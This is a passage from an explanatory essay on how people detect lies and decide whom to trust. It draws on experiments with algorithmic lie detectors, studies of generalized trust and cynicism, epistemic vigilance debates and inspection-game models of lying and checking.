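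Most false positives are not testimonial injustice in this sense. If the match doubted a real visit because the sender had once joked about being an only child, the doubt would be mistaken but not prejudiced. Prejudice can also work through procedures that look neutral. The Dutch tax office chose which benefit applications to check using a computer model that took account of whether applicants were Dutch citizens. The Dutch data protection authority later judged this discriminatory. The National Research Council cites evidence that honest members of stigmatized groups may react to a polygraph test the way examiners expect liars to react.

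Hearers face a harder choice when membership of a group does predict dishonesty. McKenzie writes that criminals tend to recruit people they already trust, so investigators should expect some fraud rings to consist of people from one community and should not drop a case because the suspects share a background. McKenzie also notes that US financial companies are not allowed to use postcodes to assess customers, although postcodes are very informative, because lenders once used them to shut out whole neighbourhoods. Investigators can follow the links between known fraudsters without treating every applicant of the same nationality as a suspect.

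The threshold formula can't settle this question because it adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. It counts ten wrong doubts the same whether they fall on ten people or on one person ten times. An employer, a landlord and a benefits office may all wrongly doubt the same member of a distrusted group, who may find it much harder to recover than people who are each doubted once. The survey by Markowitz, Serota and Levine found that some groups already feel less trusted than others.

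### Why people hesitate to accuse

Wrongly accusing someone of lying can also harm the accuser, whom others may blame. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how willing people are to accuse a stranger. The researchers had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. The researchers told these judges that half the statements were lies, paid them £0.50 for a correct answer, and warned them that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

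Judges who worked without help accused only 19% of the writers, and they were right 46% of the time. Wrongly accusing a writer cost the judges as much as wrongly believing one, so the threshold was 50% and they had no financial reason to prefer believing. The researchers see the low accusation rate as support for truth-default theory. But the judges had to consider honesty, so they were not just presuming it. They may not have wanted to take a stranger's bonus. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges disbelieved about 43% of messages. This suggests that the cost to the writer made a difference, although those studies also differed from this one in other ways.

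The researchers also trained an algorithm to detect the lies. It was right 67% of the time, identifying 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths. In one group, every judge saw the algorithm's verdict, and 87% accepted a verdict of "truth" but only 40% accepted a verdict of "lie". Judges in another group could buy the verdict for £0.05, and about a third did. Of the buyers who got a verdict of "lie", 85% made the accusation.

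People who bought a verdict may have followed it more often only because those inclined to follow it were the ones who bought it. Suppose that a third of people would follow a "lie" verdict 85% of the time whether or not they had bought it, and that the rest ignore the algorithm and accuse about 20% of writers, as people do without help. Then 40% of judges shown a "lie" verdict unasked would make an accusation, which is what happened. Buyers were not clearly more prone to accuse in general. When the researchers took requests but withheld the verdict, people who had asked for it accused 28% of writers and those who had not accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

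von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto the machine. That could do a lot of damage where lies are rare. If 7% of statements were lies, this algorithm's accusations would be right only about 11% of the time, yet its most willing users would act on most of them.

People follow a lie-detection algorithm less readily when they can see how confident it is. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge ten statements each, about experiences such as surgery or a car accident. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful. Half the participants were told that the detector was right 89% of the time and the others that it was right 54% of the time, and its verdicts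 matched those figures.

Participants marked their own judgement on the same scale. They moved an average of 19 points out of 100 towards truthful when the detector rated a statement deceptive, but only 5 points towards deceptive when it rated one truthful. They also moved further from accusations made with higher confidence, even when the detector was highly accurate.

Participants seem to have been especially unwilling to accept a confident accusation, since the gap between their ratings and the detector's verdict grew with its confidence only when the verdict was deception. The scale itself could account for part of the effect of confidence. A participant who ignored the detector and always chose the midpoint would be 45 points from a very confident verdict and 5 from a hesitant one. But this would widen the gap equally for both kinds of verdict.

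This made their judgements worse. On the accuracy index the National Research Council used for the polygraph, the accurate detector scored 0.90 alone, but participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. Those who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies tended to stray further from its verdicts. Loconte and colleagues think this overconfidence explains some of the resistance, and that a presumption of honesty and the social consequences of a false accusation may explain more. The social consequences are the least certain explanation, because participants had no money at stake and nothing would happen to the people they accused.

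In the experiment, half the statements were lies, so participants would have done better to trust the accurate detector. Their caution would be easier to defend where lies are rare. If 7% of statements were lies and a detector classified 89% of both truths and lies correctly, about 62 of every 100 people it flagged as liars would be honest.

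## Whether trusting people are easier to fool

People who generally expect strangers to be honest seem to be about as good at spotting lies as people who don't, though many managers would expect otherwise. In *Not Pollyannas*, Carter and Weber (2010) told 46 business students about a company that had suffered from dishonest job applicants, and asked which of two equally capable managers should do the interviews. Sue assumed that everyone she met was basically trustworthy, while Colleen distrusted people until she had evidence in their favour. Thirty-nine students chose Colleen, and their most common explanation was that people like Sue are gullible.

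### Measuring trust and gullibility

Generalized trust is how far a person expects strangers to be honest. An early questionnaire on it, Rotter's 1967 Interpersonal Trust Scale, asks how far people agree with 25 statements, such as ones about whether parents keep their promises and salespeople describe their products honestly. Carter and Weber wrote that the older trust scales were mostly unreliable and predicted behaviour poorly. They used a newer scale by Yamagishi and Kosugi, with six statements such as "Most people are basically honest".

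Trust questions can also measure two slightly different things. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) gave 265 British adults a mixture of common trust questions, and the answers fell into two groups. One was about other people, such as whether most of them would take advantage of you, and the other was about the respondents themselves, such as whether they find it difficult to trust. The two scores correlated at 0.64, so some people think well of strangers but hesitate to rely on them, or the reverse.

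None of these questions measures whether a person notices warning signs, but the gullibility scale by Teunisse and colleagues does, through its items on insensitivity to cues. People who score high on gullibility are admitting a fault, while those who score high on trust may simply have an accurate opinion of their neighbours. The gullibility scale is weakened by its reliance on self-ratings, because someone who has never found out about the lies they believed may think they are hard to fool.

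### Why trusting people might be better judges

In the 1980 article that the first section drew on, Rotter reviewed the research and concluded that people who score high on trust are no more gullible than people who score low. The conclusion depends partly on definitions. Rotter defined trust as believing someone when there is no clear reason to disbelieve them, and gullibility as believing foolishly or naively. Someone who trusts only in Rotter's sense can't be gullible. But people who score high on a trust questionnaire might keep believing even when a clear reason for doubt appears, so researchers still had to test whether they are more gullible.

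Yamagishi argued that trust is a form of social intelligence. In his view, trusting people take more risks with strangers, so they deal with them more often and learn what dishonest people are like. Distrustful people avoid strangers, which protects them but gives them fewer chances to learn. Suppose one stranger in five is dishonest, and in a year a trusting person deals with 100 strangers and a distrustful person with ten. The trusting person can compare about 20 dishonest people with 80 honest ones, and the distrustful person about two with eight. The distrustful person also misses out on about 72 honest people, some of whom might have become friends or business partners.

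Yamagishi also suggested the reverse, that being good at spotting liars might make people more trusting. They can safely assume that most strangers are honest because they will notice the exceptions, whereas people who are bad at spotting liars are safer assuming the worst. Under either explanation, trusting people should be better at telling lies from truths.

Carter and Weber tested this prediction with recordings of business students in practice interviews for a real job. Some interviewees had to answer truthfully, while others had to tell at least three substantial lies to make themselves more attractive to an employer. The researchers paid each interviewee $20 and promised another $20 if a supposed expert in lie detection believed them. They then chose four honest and four dishonest interviews. Twenty-nine people who had filled in the trust scale several days earlier watched all eight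 and judged whether each applicant had lied.

The more trusting judges classified more applicants correctly (a correlation of 0.53), which suggests that the 39 students had picked the wrong manager. Trust was related to recognizing liars (0.54) but hardly at all to recognizing honest applicants (0.12). Carter and Weber had predicted this difference, because people remember being hurt by a liar they believed but may never find out that they wrongly doubted an honest person. Trust also predicted how well judges could tell liars from honest applicants, and the researchers found no significant relationship between trust and a general bias towards judging applicants honest or dishonest. The less trusting judges were just as confident in their judgements of the liars, and somewhat more willing to hire them.

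### Reasons to doubt the result

With only 29 judges, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.75. There were also only eight applicants. The more trusting judges said they had paid more attention to fidgeting and to applicants' voices. If the four liars happened to be people who fidget, those judges would have done well with them but might have done badly with four other liars. The researchers had also favored interviews with more and bigger lies when choosing the recordings.

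A correlation of 0.53 is hard to reconcile with how little people differ in their ability to spot lies. In the experiment where 50 people judged one another, most of the spread in judges' accuracy came from luck, and real differences in skill had a spread of only about 1.7 percentage points (√(3² − 2.5²) ≈ 1.7). When each judge sees only eight recordings, luck produces a spread of about 18 points. If skill varied as little among Carter and Weber's judges, even a trait that matched skill perfectly would have an expected correlation with their scores of only about 0.1 (1.7 / √(1.7² + 18²) ≈ 0.09). Skill may vary more when people judge whole interviews, but it would have to vary far more to explain a correlation of 0.53.

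The mechanism is also doubtful, because experience can teach people to recognize liars only if liars look or sound different, and Hartwig and Bond found that the differences are slight. Police officers meet far more liars than most people do, but in the experiments they were no better at catching liars. Someone who has dealt with 100 strangers may have learned how many of them are honest but not how to tell which ones.

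Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024) tested the idea again, using somewhat different methods, in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*. They found no relationship between generalized trust and accuracy. Accounts conflict on whether they found a relationship between trust and truth bias. Bertram and colleagues, who describe the replication as large-scale, write that trusting people showed a stronger truth bias. FORRT's *Not Pollyannas*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed and states that trust predicted neither accuracy nor truth bias.

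Whether trusting people believe more lies depends on which account is right. If they have a stronger truth bias but are no better or worse than others at telling lies from truths, they will believe more lies and doubt fewer honest people, like the trusting hearer in the first section. If trust affects neither, they will misjudge the same people as everyone else. On both accounts, Carter and Weber's main finding failed to replicate.

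Carter and Weber suggested another test of the social intelligence account: making people temporarily more or less trusting. They expected no effect on accuracy, because a passing mood can't give people years of experience with strangers. By that reasoning, the squinting experiments by Stel and colleagues would need a different explanation, even though their finding that distrustful judges did worse may seem to support the account.

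### Whether trusting people believe more of what they hear

Bertram and colleagues tested more directly whether trusting people believe things more readily. They ran three studies with 679 people in total and measured trust and belief on separate occasions, so that answering the trust questions would not influence people's judgements.

In the first study, 265 British adults judged 37 statements, such as "drinking alcohol lowers the body's core temperature", as probably true or probably false. People in a pilot study had disagreed about all of them. Participants accepted about half the statements, and trusting people accepted no more than others.

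That is not very surprising, because the statements appeared on a blank background, with no speaker to trust. In the second study, with 190 people, each statement appeared in a speech bubble next to an icon of the earlier participant who supposedly wrote it. Participants now chose between "The participant is telling me the truth" and "lying to me". In the third, 223 Americans played jurors and judged ten short witness statements about thefts and traffic offences. They believed about two-thirds of the witnesses. Trust made no detectable difference in either study.

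These are fairly precise null results. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, someone with the highest possible score on the trust questions would have believed only about 8 percentage points more of the statements than someone with the lowest. In all three studies, people with a better opinion of others in general believed slightly fewer statements, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

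The third study is the best evidence, because witnesses have reasons to lie and a juror's job is to decide whom to believe. The trivia statements are weaker evidence, because a participant who knows about alcohol and body temperature doesn't need to trust anybody, and few people would lie to a stranger about it. People also found all the statements hard to judge, and participants had to give a verdict on each. The studies therefore can't show whether trusting people are slower to become suspicious when nobody has asked them about honesty. If they are, they could still be easier to fool in ordinary life.

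### Why people underestimate strangers

Carter and Weber's point about which mistakes people remember applies to more than spotting liars. People usually find out whether a stranger deserved their trust only if they gave it. A passer-by who gives £20 to the woman at the railway station will see whether she posts it back, but one who walks on will never know whether she was honest.

Such one-sided feedback can make people too cynical even if each of them learns sensibly from experience. Suppose that 80% of strangers repay a loan, and that 100 people each lend to one stranger. Eighty of them get their money back and keep lending, and over the years they correctly learn that about 80% of strangers repay. The other 20 lose their money and never lend again, so they can't find out that most strangers repay. If they go on believing that nobody does, the average estimate among the 100 people is 64%.

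Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this explanation in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of people who had played a game with money, and decided whether to trust each one. In the game, one player can hand money to another, which increases the total, and the second player then shares the proceeds or keeps everything. Some participants learned after every decision how the person in the video had behaved. Others learned this only after choosing to trust, as usually happens in life, and a third group was never told.

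Participants underestimated how many of the people were trustworthy, even when they could earn money for accurate estimates. Those who received feedback on everyone became less cynical than the other two groups, so full feedback seems to correct the mistake. The experiment is less conclusive about what causes the mistake, because participants already had low expectations when it began.

Other research has found the same pessimism about lying and cheating. In *People Overestimate the Dishonesty of Others*, Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad (2024) gave people a chance to cheat for money without consequences and asked them what percentage of others would do so. The team's *Beliefs versus Reality* combines 31 comparisons of these estimates with actual behavior, from 11 experiments with 8,126 participants. On average, participants overestimated the share of people who would be dishonest by 13.6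 percentage points.

The researchers have a different explanation, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*. Real money makes people more aware of their own temptation to lie, and they may assume that others feel it as strongly and give in. People could make this assumption without any bad experience with strangers. Both explanations could be true, but their remedies differ. If one-sided feedback is the cause, people should become less cynical when they see how the strangers they turned away would have behaved. If they are projecting their own temptation, removing the money should help more.

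### Cynical about people, trusting in conversation

People underestimate strangers' honesty yet lean towards believing what they hear, partly because they still expect most people to be honest. Bertram and colleagues asked participants what percentage of people they would expect to lie to them in any given interaction. The average answer was 37% in the first two studies and 41% in the third. Someone who expects 41% of people to lie still thinks each speaker is more likely to be honest than not. If believing a lie is as bad as doubting the truth, and nothing else distinguishes the speakers, that person should believe all of them. A cynic can therefore have a strong truth bias, and a change in expected lying from 20% to 40% need not change any judgements.

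These expectations seem much too high compared with the usual estimates of how much of what people say is false. The participants may have been pessimistic, or they may have been thinking of whole conversations, which are more likely than single statements to contain a lie. They expected fewer lies from people they knew well, an average of 29% from friends and 30% from family, against 41% from colleagues.

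People also don't seem to rely much on such estimates when judging a statement. In the first two studies, those who expected more lying believed just as many statements as those who expected less. This seems to count against Street's view that hearers with little other information rely on what they expect in the situation. Street could reply that a person's opinion of people in general is a poor guide to what they expect from someone writing trivia statements for a psychology study.

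People also get less feedback on misplaced trust in conversation than in lending. A lender notices when the money isn't repaid, but a listener who believes a lie often never finds out. If most lies go unnoticed, listeners get few of the unpleasant surprises that make lenders cynical. People may also think strangers are less trustworthy with money than with news, because the strangers they remember are the ones who took their money.

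### Trust and income

Trusting people can be fooled more often without believing a larger share of lies. In the earlier example, the trusting person deals with 100 strangers a year, 20 of them dishonest, and the distrustful person deals with ten, two of them dishonest. If each dishonest stranger tells one lie and both people believe 53% of lies, like the average judge in the laboratory, the trusting person falls for about 11 lies a year and the distrustful person for about one. The difference will be larger if scammers pick out people who look credulous. But the trusting person also has 80 honest dealings to the other's eight, and whether these make up for the extra lies believed depends on how valuable honest dealings are.

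Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2016), in *The Right Amount of Trust*, studied whether trusting people are easier to fool by comparing people's trust with their incomes. They used the European Social Survey, which asks people to say, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. Income rose with trust up to a point and then fell. The highest earners trusted others a good deal, but not completely. Trusting too much or too little was associated with a loss of income comparable to the loss from not going to college.

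In their interpretation, people who trust too little avoid being cheated but miss profitable opportunities, while people who trust too much take too many risks and are cheated more often. People do best when their trust roughly matches how trustworthy others are, so the best level of trust is higher where more people are honest. A person could therefore damage their prospects by moving from an honest town to a dishonest one and keeping the same opinion of strangers.

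The survey can't establish that trust causes the difference in income. Well-paid people may be more trusting because they can afford to lose £100 to a dishonest borrower. Someone who has lost their savings to a fraudster will probably have become both poorer and less trusting. People with good jobs may also live and work among people who treat them honestly, so that both their trust and their income come from their surroundings. These explanations account more easily for the low incomes of distrustful people than for the dip in income at the top of the trust scale, where there are fewer alternatives to the economists' explanation. Even there, people who answer 10 may differ from those who answer 8 in other ways, such as how carefully they respond to surveys.

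An experiment that changed people's trust and then followed their earnings would be better evidence. It could start with Fetchenhauer and Dunning's feedback method, which made people less cynical by giving them accurate information about strangers. Researchers would then have to test whether the change lasts outside the laboratory and whether people act on it when their own money is at risk.

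## Why most speakers stay honest

Most speakers stay honest partly because liars sometimes get caught and partly because many people dislike lying even when nobody could find out. Researchers disagree about which reason matters more, and about how much listeners' wariness helps keep speakers honest.

Honesty needs explaining because lying is so easy. Biologists have a similar problem with animal signals and often solve it with the handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable if faking it would take more resources than a faker can spare. A sickly peacock can't grow a magnificent tail, so a magnificent tail is good evidence of health. Speech lacks this safeguard because, as Olivier Morin points out in *No communication without reputation, no reputation without communication*, a discussion on the website of the International Cognition and Culture Institute, words take almost no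 effort to utter, whether or not they are true. The dater who invented a visiting sister typed no more than one whose sister had really come. Morin concludes that some deterrent must keep speakers honest, meaning a penalty that liars suffer after the lie.

### Why hearers might have to be vigilant

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people could not rely on one another's words so heavily unless they were fairly good at deciding what to believe. Epistemic vigilance is their name for the mental mechanisms by which hearers assess speakers and messages before accepting them. Their argument has five steps:

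1. Speaking and listening both take effort, so people keep doing them only if both sides usually gain.
2. Hearers gain by learning things that are true and relevant.
3. Speakers gain by getting hearers to think or act in a certain way, and a falsehood sometimes does this better than the truth.
4. If hearers believed everything, speakers would mislead them so often that listening would no longer be worthwhile.
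5. People still listen to each other all the time, so hearers must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit.

Sperber and colleagues accept that the third step doesn't apply everywhere. Much of what people say is honest because they have nothing to gain by lying, as when parents teach their children or two people carry a sofa downstairs.

The fourth step is the most doubtful because it depends on how often people would lie to hearers who believed everything. Suppose a true message is worth £1 to the hearer and a lie costs £5. Believing everything then pays as long as fewer than one message in six is a lie. If 7% are lies, the hearer still gains an average of 58p a message (0.93 × £1 − 0.07 × £5), compared with £1 if every message were true.

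The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, separates two versions of the argument for vigilance. In the stronger version, communication would collapse without it. In the weaker version, hearers could manage without vigilance but do better with it, provided that it does more good than harm. The 7% figure seems to favour the weaker version, but hearers may already have been vigilant when it was measured. Nobody has measured how much people would lie if they knew that everyone would believe them.

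### What vigilance checks

Hearers can judge a message by its source or its content. A good source must be both competent and well-meaning, and the same person may be a good source on one occasion and a bad one on another. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who knows a lot about Japanese prints but deserves less trust when she is selling one. Judging each speaker on each topic takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. In a 2006 experiment by Willis and Todorov, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as other people did with no time limit.

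Some content is implausible whoever the source is, such as a drunk's claim that there is a white elephant around the corner. Other content is plausible but conflicts with what the hearer already believes. If Lucy says Gil is 22, and you thought he was a doctor, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's job, because medical training takes too long for both to be true.

Checking a message against what we already believe takes little effort, according to Sperber and colleagues, because understanding the message brings related beliefs to mind. Someone who reads that the sender's sister is coming has to think about the sender's family to make sense of it. If the sender once mentioned being an only child, the reader may notice the conflict without deliberately looking for lies.

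Sperber and colleagues also raise a problem for default trust. If people examine a message only when something seems wrong, they need a way to notice that. Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking through a crowd. In their view, people in a crowd can trust each other not to collide because everyone pays a little attention to where others are going, and more when someone is careless or aggressive.

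Grodniewicz argues in *Effective filtering* that this brings Sperber's theory close to Levine's, since a hearer must notice a trigger before it can end the presumption of honesty. Michaelian replies that people following a conversation already pay enough attention to notice odd behaviour, without a separate process that looks for lies. The two accounts would be hard to tell apart in an experiment, because in both a hearer pays little attention to honesty until something stands out.

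### Watching for lies and catching them

Michaelian's main objection is that people can watch for lies without catching many. He calls watching for lies "bare vigilance", and calls it "effective vigilance" when it often succeeds. The argument from the survival of communication requires effective vigilance, but he finds that most of the evidence supports only bare vigilance.

Research on faces shows that people judge trustworthiness quickly, without showing that those judgments are correct. People tend to trust those with babyish faces, though there is no obvious reason to think such people are more honest.

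The research on children has a similar gap. By the age of two, children often contradict statements they think are false, and by four they can predict that a dishonest person will say something untrue. In one experiment, Mascaro and Sperber told children that a puppet always lied. Three-year-olds tended to believe the puppet anyway, while older children concluded that the opposite of what it said was true. The older children used the warning well, but the experiment didn't test whether they could recognize a liar without one. Adults who try to spot liars from behaviour alone do barely better than chance.

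Michaelian concludes that hearers' vigilance helps only a little. Hearers catch the occasional liar whose behaviour is strange enough to make them stop and think. Since they miss most lies and people still find it worthwhile to listen, he infers that lies must be rare for some other reason. He proposes that speakers have an honesty bias, which he thinks arises because liars risk their reputation, tend to feel bad and have to work harder. They must invent a consistent story, hold back the truth and watch how the hearer reacts.

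The effort of lying probably matters more for long stories than for short ones. A false alibi has many details to keep straight, but an excuse to a dating match such as "my sister is visiting" has hardly any, and may be easier than admitting that one has lost interest. Lying damages a speaker's reputation only if somebody finds out, whereas guilt doesn't depend on the hearer.

Michaelian accepts that people often discover lies later, but he uses "vigilance" only for detecting a lie as someone tells it. A liar still has reason to fear being discovered later. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call vigilance, and the rest is about whether speakers stay honest because hearers can discover lies, by whatever means.

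### How occasional detection could deter lies

In *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), a reply to Michaelian, Dan Sperber argues that vigilance makes a lie less likely to work and more likely to damage the liar's reputation later. Vigilance may therefore prevent many lies even if hearers rarely catch one.

Grodniewicz distinguishes two ways that filtering out lies can work. It works in real time if it stops a hearer from believing a particular lie, and the experiments show that it usually doesn't. It works in the long term if the risk of being caught discourages people from lying. Grodniewicz argues that filtering does work in the long term, and that people hear few lies because hearers catch some of them.

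The diary study by DePaulo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how strong this deterrent could be. Students knew that about 23% of their lies had been discovered. At that risk, a lie is worth telling only if the harm from being discovered is less than about 3.3 times the gain from succeeding (0.77 / 0.23). For community members, who knew that 15% of their lies had been discovered, the limit is about 5.7 times. Most of the recorded lies were trivial, so discovery probably did little harm. At the same risk, a lie that could end a marriage or a career would not be worth telling unless the liar had a great deal to gain. These rates cover only lies that people chose to tell, and they may have avoided riskier ones.

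For reputation to deter lying, other people must also learn who lied. Morin describes someone who promises you a tree full of apples when it is really a poisonous manchineel. You would need to know that you had identified the tree correctly and that the speaker was malicious, not mistaken. You would then have to tell others, and they would have to believe you. Gossip can be false too, so explaining honest speech by reputation is circular, because reputations are reliable only if people gossip honestly.

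Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, replied to Morin that hearers don't need to establish malice. They can place less trust in anyone whose information turned out to be harmful, which gives careless speakers a reason to be careful as well. Morin answered that shunning honest but ignorant people is wasteful, because they can't be frightened into knowing more and may have something useful to say next time. Thom Scott-Phillips, whose book had prompted the discussion, maintained that reputation keeps communication stable but admitted he had no good answers yet about how such a system began.

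In *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, Shieber doubts that reputations closely match honesty even now. Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but thinks they mainly monitor status. In a 2009 study by Antonakis and Dalgas, adults and children who judged politicians' competence from photographs alone predicted over 70% of election results, which suggests that voters respond to looks. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that people often accept a reputation only because others do.

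This weakens Sperber's argument most when people judge strangers they know little about. A buyer who finds that a seller lied about a bicycle has much better evidence of the seller's honesty than a photograph would give. But if popular or powerful liars keep their reputations after they are caught, the threat of discovery will do little to keep them honest.

### Lying and checking as a game

The earlier formula for deciding when to doubt someone assumed that the share of liars stays the same however listeners behave. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, removes the need for that assumption. In an inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule while another decides whether to check.

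Imagine a second-hand bicycle with worn brakes, whose seller could say that they are new. If the buyer doesn't check, the lie adds *g* to the price, say £10. If the buyer checks, the seller loses *L*, say £40 of later sales after a bad review. Checking costs the buyer *k*, £1 worth of time, and believing the lie costs *h*, £50 for repairs. (*L* and *h* are now sums of money, not shares of messages.)

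| | Buyer checks | Buyer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller is honest** | Seller £0, buyer −£1 | Seller £0, buyer £0 |
| **Seller lies** | Seller −£40, buyer −£1 | Seller +£10, buyer −£50 |

If buyers never checked, every seller would lie, and buyers would then start checking. If they always checked, no seller would lie, so checking would be a waste of time and buyers would stop. The only stable outcome is what game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, in which sellers sometimes lie, buyers sometimes check, and neither side can do better by changing.

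Let *q* be the share of buyers who check. A lie earns the seller *g* from the buyers who don't check and loses *L* with those who do. Lying and honesty pay equally well when:

(1 − *q*) × *g* = *q* × *L*, which gives *q* = *g* / (*g* + *L*) = 10/50 = 20%

Let *p* be the share of sellers who lie. Checking always costs *k*, while not checking costs *p* × *h* on average. The two cost the same when:

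*k* = *p* × *h*, which gives *p* = *k* / *h* = 1/50 = 2%

In 1,000 sales, 20 sellers lie. Buyers check four of those 20 bicycles and believe the other 16 sellers. One buyer in five could always check while the rest never do, so nobody has to decide at random. The buyers who never check can trust by default and be right 98% of the time, partly because sellers can't tell them from the buyers who always check. Levine's trusting hearers and Sperber's vigilant ones could therefore live in the same town and depend on each other.

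In this game, checks that catch more lies are better deterrents, so inspecting the brakes deters sellers much better than studying their faces. If a check caught only half the lies, buyers would have to check twice as often (40% of the time) to deter sellers, and lying would have to double to 4% before checking became worthwhile. If it caught fewer than one lie in five, these lies would stay profitable even if every buyer checked.

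### Why heavier penalties may not reduce lying

The table shows what happens when one of the four amounts changes.

| Change | Buyers who check | Sellers who lie | Lies believed in 1,000 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 16 |
| Penalty rises from £40 to £90 | 10% | 2% | 18 |
| Gain from lying rises from £10 to £20 | 33% | 2% | 13 |
| Cost of checking falls from £1 to 50p | 20% | 1% | 8 |
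| Harm from a lie falls from £50 to £25 | 20% | 4% | 32 |

More than doubling the penalty has no effect on how often sellers lie. It makes lying less attractive at first, but buyers then have less reason to check, and fewer of them do until lying is as profitable as it was before. Slightly more lies succeed as a result. The share of sellers who lie depends only on the buyer's costs, *k* and *h*.

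Tsebelis (1990) reached this conclusion about criminals and the police, arguing that heavier penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, found the same in two models, one where neither side is fully informed and one with more strategies to choose from. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, states the general principle that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

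By the same reasoning, a greater temptation to lie leads to more checking rather than more lying. The high estimates of lying in job interviews can still fit this result, because applicants' claims are often hard to check, and in the game people lie more when checking is harder.

The result depends on hearers being free to stop checking when speakers become honest. A marketplace could instead commit to inspecting 21% of bicycles, whatever sellers did. Lying would no longer be profitable, so self-interested sellers would stop. The inspections would cost about 21p a sale, whereas buyers who do their own checking lose an average of £1 a sale in checks and repairs. Those buyers can't copy the marketplace, because as soon as sellers became honest, each buyer would save money by not checking. Raising the penalty to £90 would cut the inspection rate needed to just over 10%, so a heavier penalty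 is useful when somebody has committed to a fixed rate of checking. In a passage that Grodniewicz quotes, Levine makes the related point that it is more efficient for societies to prevent deception through culture, religion and upbringing than to evolve better lie detectors.

The penalty must also leave the hearer's own payoffs unchanged. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), which is about tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent. For instance, a tax office that keeps the fines has more reason to inspect when fines go up. If a buyer who caught a lying seller received £50 in compensation, checking would become worthwhile at half the previous rate of lying, so only 1% of sellers would lie. A harsh penalty could also increase lying. Some people are reluctant to accuse a stranger who would lose money, and they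 may avoid checking for the same reason.

Finally, the game assumes that people anticipate each other's reactions. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this in the laboratory and concluded that people don't reason this far, so punishment does deter them. A seller who hears about the £90 penalty may stop lying without working out that buyers will soon be less careful.

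Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) notes that many field studies have found no less crime where punishment is heavier. The game predicts this result, but it could also occur because offenders don't know the penalties.

### Honesty when nobody can check

If buyers couldn't check the brakes, every seller in the game would lie. The die-rolling experiments, in which people report their own rolls for money, come close to this situation. In 2019, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 429 such experiments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, according to Grodniewicz, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

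If people are paid £1 for each spot they report on a die roll, those who are honest will earn an average of £3.50, while those who always claim a six will earn £6. A group that gives up three-quarters of that extra £2.50 will average a little over £4.10. People in the group may differ widely, from those who lie as much as they can to those who don't lie at all.

Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. The wish to be honest fits Michaelian's view that lying takes an emotional toll. The wish to appear honest is closer to Sperber's view, because it concerns what other people think. No one can prove that a participant falsely reported a six, but people may suspect it, so a participant who lies may report a four instead to look more believable.

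Grodniewicz thinks these results support the view that occasional detection keeps people honest. The support is indirect, since nobody could expose an individual liar in the experiments. People may have learned to value honesty because parents and friends caught them lying, or for other reasons.

*The co-evolution of honesty and strategic vigilance* suggests that unselfish honesty evolved because it convinced wary partners that a person was worth cooperating with. If so, Sperber could be right about where honesty came from and Michaelian about what sustains it today. The die-rolling results would look much the same if this hypothesis were wrong.

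Aversion to lying is easy to add to the game. Let *c* be the discomfort a seller feels after any lie, whether or not the buyer checks. The share of buyers who check then becomes:

*q* = (*g* − *c*) / (*g* + *L*)

Mild discomfort about lying, equivalent to losing £5, works like a heavier penalty. Buyers check 10% of the time instead of 20%, but sellers still lie 2% of the time. If the discomfort outweighs the £10 gain from lying, sellers stay honest even if nobody checks. A bad review can't achieve this, however damaging it is, because sellers get one only if somebody discovers the lie.

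People differ in how much they dislike lying. Suppose that 39% of sellers would never lie, like the fully honest people in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment, and that the rest feel no discomfort about lying. Buyers still check until only 2% of all sellers lie, or about 3.3% of those willing to lie, so the honest sellers save buyers no money. The total would fall below 2% only if more than 98% of sellers were unwilling to lie even when nobody checks.

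The share of sellers who must lie before checking is worthwhile depends on the cost of a check. If a check costs £20 and a lie does £50 of harm, that share is 40%. If 61% of sellers are willing to lie, some buyers will check. If only 30% are, no buyers will check, and the sellers' own scruples will determine how many lies buyers hear. Sperber's explanation therefore works best where lies do serious harm and checking is cheap, while Michaelian's works best where checking is difficult or barely worthwhile.

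Much of everyday conversation is of the second kind. The match could have asked for a photograph of the visiting sister, but asking would probably have been more awkward than the cancelled evening was disappointing. In such cases, the game without *c* predicts that nobody will check and that people will lie whenever they benefit from it. People do sometimes lie, but much less often than this, so either they dislike lying or they worry about being found out later by accident.

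Most of the lies that generally honest people tell are white lies. These do so little harm that speakers have little reason to feel guilty and hearers have little reason to check them, so neither conscience nor vigilance would do much to prevent them.

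## Whether we are entitled to believe what we are told

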